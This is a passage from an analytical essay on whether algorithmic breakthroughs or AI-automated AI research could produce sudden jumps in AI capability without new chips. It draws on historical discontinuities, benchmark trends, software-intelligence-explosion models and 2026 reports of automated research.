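A breakthrough might cut the cost of each token instead of making the model cleverer. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the time t that it takes to grow tenfold satisfies 3.4^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln 3.4 = 2.303 / 1.224 ≈ 1.9 years

A developer that stopped buying chips but found a way to do the same work with a tenth of the compute would have the capacity it could otherwise have expected almost two years later. A hundredfold saving equals nearly four years of growth. With the longest prompts, a tenfold saving would increase the number of streams from 14 million to 140 million, and that increase could happen as fast as engineers could install the software.

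But a tenfold cut in calculation would raise the rack's peak output only threefold. In the formula for the rack, 1.5 × B would fall to 0.15 × B, and the 869 + 0.5 × B for moving data would then limit its speed. However many users shared the rack, it could never write more than 2 million tokens a second. To gain the full factor of ten on existing chips, a method would also have to reduce the traffic to memory. Today's chips are balanced for today's methods, so a new method may well leave part of each chip idle.

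The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, so even at the slowest rate customers already see a tenfold drop in about a year. A single discovery that produced a tenfold saving would compress about a year of normal progress into weeks. That would matter a lot to AI companies, but it probably wouldn't shock everyone else unless the cheaper model could also do something new.

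### An expensive first system

But the newest models use far more tokens on each task, which reduces how much work a given amount of compute can do. Toby Ord and devrandom both expect this to limit how many copies of the first powerful system its developer can run initially.

Kimi K2.6 is a modest stand-in for such a system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit while Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token would take nearly four times as much computing to produce. If the first powerful system needed that much computing per token and ten times as many tokens per task, the 14 to 570 million streams would do the work of only about 400,000 to 15 million. If its developer could use a tenth of those racks, the range would be about 40,000 to 1.5 million.

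The low estimate is comparable to a large organisation and the high estimate to an entire workforce. For any one assumption about diversion, the estimates vary by a factor of nearly 40, mostly because the length of the prompts is uncertain. This uncertainty is much larger than that from the dispute over whether some chips are in warehouses.

Expensive inference would delay widespread use, though perhaps not for long. Growth in chips alone would take about three years to make up a factor of 37.5. If the price of a given level of performance kept falling ninefold a year, that would take about 20 months, and less at the faster rates that Epoch AI has measured. Until then the system would be scarce and expensive, so people would see what it could do before it was widely used, much as supporters of gradual change expect.

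It would also change the discovery to worry about to a method that makes a powerful but expensive system, already in use, ten times cheaper to run. Such a method would need no new training and no large, tightly connected cluster. Operators could use it immediately on the small clusters that were getting cheaper in November 2026, and run many more copies of a system already known to work.

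## Whether single discoveries produce sudden jumps in capability

A tenfold saving in compute is dangerous mainly if it arrives all at once, because a series of small improvements would leave little surplus to release. The sudden-release argument therefore depends on abrupt discoveries. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often these occur, and AI has one recent discovery big enough to examine closely.

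### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures abrupt advances by how many years early they came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 today adds 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts counted an advance as a jump if it came at least ten years early, and as a large jump if at least a hundred. It also judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the jump to stand out clearly.

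Researchers examined 38 technological trends and found that 20 had at least one jump, and 12 had a large one that clearly broke with the past. On average, these large jumps made up 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend but 14 per cent of its total progress. These shares are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends in which they expected to find jumps.

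Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traced the clear large jumps to ten events, including these five:

| Event | Trend | Years early | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 | Cables replaced ships |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 350 | Aircraft at last had the range |
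| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 | New physics, vast spending and a critical mass |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 | A missile must be very fast to fly that far at all |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | An unexpected class of materials |

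The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aircraft could not fly the 1,600 miles needed until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped in a single day, although aircraft had been getting faster steadily for years. Grace thinks that somebody watching rockets gain on aircraft could have predicted the missile's jump.

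AI agents may have a similar threshold in their reliability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the task in 0.6 per cent of attempts. Raising its reliability at each step to 99 per cent increases the completion rate to 37 per cent, and raising it to 99.9 per cent increases the rate to 90 per cent. The agent would go from useless to useful even though its reliability at each step had improved smoothly.

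Grace also found that jumps often marked the start of faster progress. The growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on just two years of competition results.

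For AI, however, a threshold of ten years' progress is far too high. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year from better chips, more spending and better algorithms combined. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. A discovery that delivered two years of progress in a week would multiply effective compute by 100, but AI Impacts' method would not count it as a jump. Its study is decent evidence that enormous jumps are rare, but the sudden-release argument requires only much smaller ones.

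### Might AI be an exception?

AI Impacts has also collected arguments that AI capability is unusually likely to jump. One is that intelligence may rest on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it gets most of the benefit at once. The group replies that jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. If today's methods already contain the idea, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which would normally bring gradual progress.

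Another argument for sudden jumps is that smooth technical progress can cross a threshold where its value rises sharply. AI Impacts responds with the example of a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons fit this account fairly well, since they were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

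The answer assumes that people know where the threshold is. Nobody invests heavily to reach a threshold they haven't noticed, and Grace writes that scientists seem not to have recognized that nuclear weapons were possible until a huge project to build them was already worthwhile. A high price also protects the public for less time in AI than in weapons, because the cost of running AI models falls quickly.

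A machine may also have to be adequate at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. For example, a car that can drive itself safely everywhere might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts points out that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers did with computer navigation. It concedes that this isn't true of every strength, since a computer that drives fast but unsafely doesn't help a human driver.

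AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps if recent AI had produced a substantial one on a measure people were already trying to improve. The best candidate for such a jump came later, in 2024.

### The reasoning models of 2024

A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, typically rewarding attempts that reach a correct answer. OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

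The Epoch Capabilities Index is one of the few measures that cover the years before and after. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

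According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of 4.2 points in 15 months. Twelve weeks later o1-mini scored 136.4, an apparent gain of 6.4 points. Its uncertainty range runs from 131 to 138, so the gain could have been anywhere from one point to eight.

Trends over many models are more reliable than a comparison of two models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted the performance of later models. On three of four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and a steeper slope. Epoch AI later analyzed the index with data to September 2026 and found gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

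On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the old line, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate or four months at the new one. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the old line would have reached. Less than 5 of those points came from the initial jump, and the rest came from faster progress afterward. The discovery therefore produced a modest jump followed by a lasting increase in the rate of progress, much like the pattern Grace found in older technologies.

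The date of the change is less certain. When Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend, the bend fell in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates a pace of about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after it. GPT-4 had led the index for about a year, so the early bend may partly reflect rivals catching up after a flat stretch. The method looks for only one break, and Epoch AI cautions that real accelerations may be more continuous.

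The index also cannot separate the effect of the new method from that of the compute that came with it. Epoch AI says that within the same few months, developers spent more compute on each answer, used more reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The method was partly a way of turning extra compute into better answers, so there may be no clean way to divide the gains between the two. Popst suggested in an Alignment Forum comment that the acceleration could be temporary, because developers were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. The idea is reasonable, but a forum comment is weak evidence.

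If so, the reasoning models fit the sudden-release argument on a small scale, because a discovery gave developers a better use for chips they could already get. The index does show a slight burst, rising 6 points in the 14 weeks between o1-mini and the full o1. That is equal to 23 points a year, compared with about 14 a year afterward. The difference is within the margin of error, though, and the trend has stayed close to a straight line since. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points in September 2026, within the 162 to 171 it expected from the trend. The pace inside companies may have changed again, since Globaia reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

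The method also spread quickly. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scored higher on the index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks. New leaders now appear more often, but they improve on the previous leader by less than GPT-4 and o1-preview did.

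All three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, making reinforcement learning easier. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could be hard to see. Still, the jump may have been smaller in work where nobody can quickly check the answers.

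### A test can leap while the index climbs

Scores on single tests have risen far more abruptly than Epoch AI's index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. At its release in March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July the foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent. On Epoch AI's index the same two models scored 155.0 and 161.6. The index therefore rose 6.6 points in five and a half months, which is about its usual rate of 14 points a year.

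Both results can be right, because a test score isn't proportional to ability. Epoch AI's index of mathematics tests uses this formula, and the main index rests on the same statistical theory:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Take an invented test whose questions are all equally difficult, with a equal to 1, and a model that improves by the same amount each time:

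| Ability minus difficulty | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% |
| −3 | 5% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |

The score barely changes at first, rises by 90 percentage points in three steps, and then barely changes again. Scores on a new test designed to be too hard for current models start at the bottom of this curve, so steady progress should produce a sudden rise. An index that combines many tests of different difficulty smooths out these rises.

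However, the index's straight trend line can't show that the consequences of AI progress will also be steady. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. If hacking ability jumped, the public would be exposed to that jump even if the average rose smoothly. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where equal intervals come from modelling assumptions and need not represent equal differences in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that the index loses some of its meaning by combining many tests.

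Scores on the ARC tests also jumped without a new model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This is the score to compare with other models. On the same day Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model can see as it works. The extra 37 points were a capability overhang, meaning ability the model already had, which better software made usable at once.

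### Small teams can find methods

Discovering a method often takes a tiny fraction of the compute later used to apply it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used in the initial training of two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Grok 4's training run took about 12 million times as much.

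Barnett then asked which methods researchers could still have found under a limit on compute. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically.

Much of this research could therefore continue during a pause in large training runs. But among methods that needed more than negligible computation, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

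These figures leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more compute. They also leave out the secret methods of closed developers and everything done after initial training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Barnett adds that researchers under a real cap on compute would probably learn to use it more efficiently.

The catalogue also suggests why single discoveries rarely have a large effect right away. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady rise in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Ten changes in a year that each cut the compute needed by a tenth would together make training almost three times as efficient, which is close to the historical rate, though none would be alarming on its own. Developers often bundle such changes into one new model, so the public sees a larger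 step than the researchers did.

### From a small experiment to a full-size model

A method that works in a small experiment can fail in a large one. Its advantage may shrink as models grow, and some faults, such as unstable training, may appear only at full size. Barnett notes that only some of the papers he studied tested their method at large scale. He also notes that confirming a method can take much more compute than finding it, often spread over several later papers. The transformer appeared in 2017, five years before ChatGPT made its importance obvious to the public.

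Plentiful compute shortens this process but does not eliminate it. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so a trial a tenth as large would take about three days and one a hundredth as large about seven hours. Working out why a trial failed, and rewriting the software so that thousands of chips run the new method efficiently, could take far longer than the trials themselves. Even if everything worked at the first attempt, the full-size model would not be ready for nearly five weeks.

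Some methods can improve a model without another long training run. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to a model they have already trained, and Barnett notes that this has generally used much less compute than the initial run, though that may change as developers spend more on it. A better harness needs no training. Methods that improve finished models are therefore the most likely to be running on existing chips within weeks.

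## Whether AI doing AI research could produce a jump without new chips

An AI system, rather than a person, may find the next method that improves a finished model. People who expect a sudden jump now most often name automated AI research as the trigger. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

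The form of AI-driven AI research that matters for accumulated compute is the software feedback loop, which requires no new chips. AI systems improve AI methods, the better methods yield better or cheaper AI systems, and those systems improve the methods further.

### One turn of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI developer. From then on, the loop could run like this:

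1. The developer finishes training the system and uses the same chips to run copies of it.
2. The copies do research. They propose changes, write code, run experiments and study the results.
3. They find an improvement, such as a way to run the same model with half the compute.
4. The developer installs it, and the chips can now run twice as many copies.
5. The larger workforce starts on the next improvement.

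Each improvement in software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Eth and Davidson show how these effects compete in a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

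If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so an endless series of them would fit into eight months. Nobody expects the doublings to go on forever. Genewein and colleagues note that this kind of growth normally slows into an S-shaped curve well before it becomes infinite, and that nobody knows at what point AI research would start to slow.

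Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before, and fizzles if it takes more.

### What r measures

Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research ever done on the problem, so a field with 100 researcher-years behind it doubles its effort when the total reaches 200.

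If S is software efficiency and E is cumulative effort, S grows in proportion to E^r. To double S, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. In the loop, the workforce doubles whenever S does, which halves the time that a given amount of effort takes. Therefore:

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

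The table shows what follows if the first doubling after full automation takes a month:

| r | Each doubling's time compared with the last | Next three doublings | Gain in efficiency after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 41, 55 and 74 days | about 14-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days each | 64-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 27, 24 and 22 days | about 600-fold |
| 3 | 0.63 | 19, 12 and 8 days | the formula reaches infinity in under three months |

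At r = 0.7 the feedback loop is slowing down, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that with the yearly improvement of today's best AI systems, which comes from software, new chips and higher spending combined. A society that had only just adjusted to today's pace would see a similar pace continue after AI could do research. So the sudden-release argument could be partly right even if r were below 1.

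The one-month starting point is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and suppose that a much larger research workforce might cut that to a month or two.

### Estimating r

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Their main source is Epoch AI's study of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. It gives a median r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Similar work on other kinds of software gives 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to divide limited resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

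Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures using their own judgement. Better training, better use of finished models and faster running multiply one another's effects, which they thought might raise r by up to a factor of two. They thought entirely new abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. That gave a range of about 1 to 4. But all the evidence came from years when researchers' compute was growing, which it would not be in the loop, so they lowered the range to roughly 0.5 to 2.

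The dividing line of 1 is exactly in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it, but they say that nobody can be confident either way. The numbers don't support a much stronger conclusion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same quantity but fixes one weakness of counting researchers. The count leaves out the extra compute each researcher received, which makes researchers look more productive than they were. The paper instead weights people and compute by how much developers spend on each. It takes algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to be tripling every year, which gives an r of 1.

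But the rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for everything developers do to improve a model. If research inputs triple each year, those two rates imply an r of about 0.4 and 2.1, so the loop could slow down or accelerate depending on which estimate is right.

The value of r can't stay constant, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above the first automated researchers, since humans are probably not as intelligent as it is physically possible to be. Estimates of the distance to the limit are very rough. In a LessWrong discussion, *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the modeller explains that the figures came from interviews with people who guessed how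 far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. He accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in his simulations, which leaves more room for very large explosions.

### The compute bottleneck

The toy model leaves out experiments. AI researchers mostly learn whether an idea works by trying it, which requires chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Davidson already considered this the strongest objection to the loop argument when presenting an early form of it to Anthropic's staff in 2023.

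Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs, called the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Applied to AI research, it reads:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, including AI labour, each measured as a multiple of today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, gives the importance of compute relative to labour. The substitution parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 extra labour always helps, though by less and less. When ρ is negative, a fixed amount of either input limits the pace of progress, however much the other grows.

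To see the limit, hold K at 1, give labour and compute equal weights (α = 0.5), and let L grow without end. If ρ is −0.2, then L^ρ is 1 divided by L^0.2, which shrinks towards zero. Only the compute term remains, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^−5 = 32. If ρ is −0.5, it approaches 0.5^−2 = 4. The table shows how quickly progress nears those ceilings:

| Research labour, as a multiple of today's | Pace of progress at ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = −0.5 |
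|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 4 |

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software-only explosion. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so Epoch used a figure for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, an unlimited number of perfect researchers would speed up progress about sixfold, and that pace would not last because ideas get harder to find.

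The ceiling is just as sensitive to α, which gets less attention. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that means α, the weight on compute, is two-thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to about 8.

### Replies to the bottleneck, and answers to them

Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. He argued that estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy, about −1.2 to −0.15, are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of workers to machines varies by only about a factor of two, while the loop would multiply labour by thousands or millions. That is a good reason to distrust the exact ceilings, but it doesn't show whether they are too high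 or too low.

He also pointed out that when labour becomes plentiful, firms eventually find ways of working that need less machinery, so long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Automated researchers who think fast could reorganise their work in days or weeks. As an extreme case, he noted that an unlimited number of AI systems could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, replacing compute entirely with labour.

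AI can't supply unlimited research labour without new chips, because AI researchers run on chips too. In the extreme case, an AI that replaced an experiment by working through the neural network's arithmetic in its own reasoning would use far more computation than the experiment itself. With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI labour can grow without taking chips from experiments only as fast as software reduces the computation each researcher needs.

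Davidson's most important reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a laboratory can run twice as many trials on the same chips, so the input that was supposed to be fixed grows. In the formula, with equal weights and ρ = 0, if only the AI researchers come to need less compute, the loop speeds up when r, measured against labour and compute together, exceeds 2. If the compute needed per trial falls at the same rate, r has to exceed only 1.

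Sceptics answer that small trials matter less than trials close in size to the largest models, and that a fixed set of chips can't run a growing number of these large trials. Davidson countered that the number of large trials the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow down as a result.

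This is his best evidence, though researchers over that decade were also working at larger and larger scales. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that each new scale may have brought its own easy discoveries, which would stop when the hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found progress of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If that holds, automated researchers confined to small trials would learn more slowly than we would expect from the historical record.

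Smarter researchers might also get more out of each experiment, by catching bugs beforehand or stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear. Davidson cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every colleague were as good as the best one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the survey does cover differences in ability, whereas the manufacturing studies count workers without considering how clever they are.

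Finally, some improvements need little compute, such as better prompts, better software around a finished model, or small adjustments to its training. Davidson argued that only one such route has to work. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could lead to a burst of growth that then stops. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Some gains also have a fixed limit. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

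Davidson concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. He based this on conversations with AI researchers and his own list of what abundant labour could do, and he accepted that a sceptic could reasonably defend a lower ceiling. He thinks the choice between −0.2 and 0 hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but it seems to matter sooner. In the table above, a thousand times as much labour makes progress 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 10 times as fast at −0.2, which is a large difference for a loop whose r may be close to 1.

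His overall estimate was a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. There is still no good measurement to replace his judgement. Two of Cunningham's co-authors had tried to use past prices to estimate how well labour replaces compute in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. The paper suggests that AI companies could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

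### How long each turn takes

Developers may have to train a new model before an improvement reaches the next generation of automated researchers, and large training runs take months. If every round of improvement had to wait for such a run, the doubling time could not keep shrinking.

Developers could trade quality for speed. In his 2023 talk, Davidson supposed that automated researchers had found a 10,000-fold improvement in training. The developer could train for three months and get the full gain, or train for one month and get a third of it. The shorter run would still give 3,333 times the old effective compute, so waiting would make little sense. Changes that need no new training run would avoid this delay.

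Each doubling would still need some minimum time. In the accelerating version of the toy model, the tenth doubling would take less than five days and the twentieth about six hours. Within that time, people or AI systems would have to devise the improvement, test it, install it and put the new researchers to work.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, argues that the infinite growth in models like Eth and Davidson's is possible only if the time for each cycle of the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, falls rapidly towards zero. If it stops falling, capability can still rise faster than any ordinary exponential, but the model doesn't predict that it will become infinite by any date. Ord therefore thinks runaway growth is harder to reach than the economic models imply.

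Even with a minimum time between AI generations, software could improve fast enough to concern a regulator. If the minimum were a month and successive generations multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the software could be 1,024 times as efficient after four months. The minimum would, however, give people a chance to test each model before starting the next. Ord lists the loss of that chance among the main dangers, because larger jumps between models leave society less opportunity to learn from the weaker ones.

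### What a larger stock of chips adds

More accumulated compute helps the loop at every stage. A developer can run more copies of the first automated researcher, though the number is uncertain, as an earlier section showed. It can also run more experiments. In the CES formula the ceiling is proportional to K, so tripling the chips used for experiments would raise a ceiling of 32 to 96. More chips also let a developer finish a training run of a given size sooner, which shortens the generation time.

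Suddenly diverting compute to research would have a more limited effect. Under the formula, doubling both inputs doubles progress. OpenAI already devoted about half of its compute to R&D in 2025, so moving the rest to research would at most double the pace, and OpenAI would lose its customers. Any further speedup would have to come from better software or other companies' chips. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute already went to experiments in 2024, so the loop would already have much of the compute it needs.

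A loop with no new chips also has to make up for the lost growth in compute. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while two kinds of software progress, better training methods and better use of finished models, each contribute about threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute supplies about 40 per cent of the total. If the chip supply froze, software would have to improve about 1.7 times as fast to keep up the current overall pace.

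In practice the chip supply won't stay fixed, and growth in chips would add to growth from better software. If a year began with automated research and ended with three times as many chips, the ceiling would rise over the year. This is why Eth and Davidson consider an explosion more likely in the real world than in their model with fixed hardware.

### The evidence from 2026

AI companies began publishing figures for automated research in 2026. In September, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

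Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to do half the work, and a tenfold speed-up would require 90 per cent. But if Claude's share kept rising as it did between February and August, the effect on overall speed would go from hard to notice to very large within a few years at most.

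In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Such a system saves its supervisor time, but a feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs a system that can work unsupervised.

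Cunningham and colleagues collect several other signs, most of which the companies or their staff reported themselves:

| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI, technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers, in a METR survey |
| Productivity gain from AI, Anthropic | about 4 times | Anthropic, in the Claude Mythos Preview system card |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times | Anthropic |
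| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents, over six months to July 2026 | 100 times | OpenAI |

The growth is impressive, but none of these figures measures improvement in AI models. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. The share of compute could rise a hundredfold only because it started at 1% or less. Models have mixed results on tests of AI research itself. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few of the harder debugging problems.

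In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 (Exame, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*). The date assumes that current trends continue, and such projects are only part of what a research organisation does. But the warning comes from people inside the companies as well as from their critics, and the date is close enough to affect what governments should do now.

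### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most careful answer so far. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and chips, and they find that it would do so if the following product exceeded 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better methods on capability

They take r, the return to research, to be 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points. In the units of their formula, this makes the last term 6.5. One more point of capability must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

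The product is then about 0.59, so the loop does not sustain itself. It still amplifies progress, so an initial improvement of one unit eventually adds up to about 2.4 units. If AI's effect on research productivity rose from 9 to 13 per cent per point, the total would be more than six units.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and different assumptions could easily reverse its result. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest of the rates they list, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate for the present. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, because developers are running so many more coding agents, which would lower r and raise the threshold. The 9 per cent could also be too high. With the index rising 14 points a year, it implies that research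 productivity more than triples every year. If productivity only doubled, the figure would be about 5 per cent.

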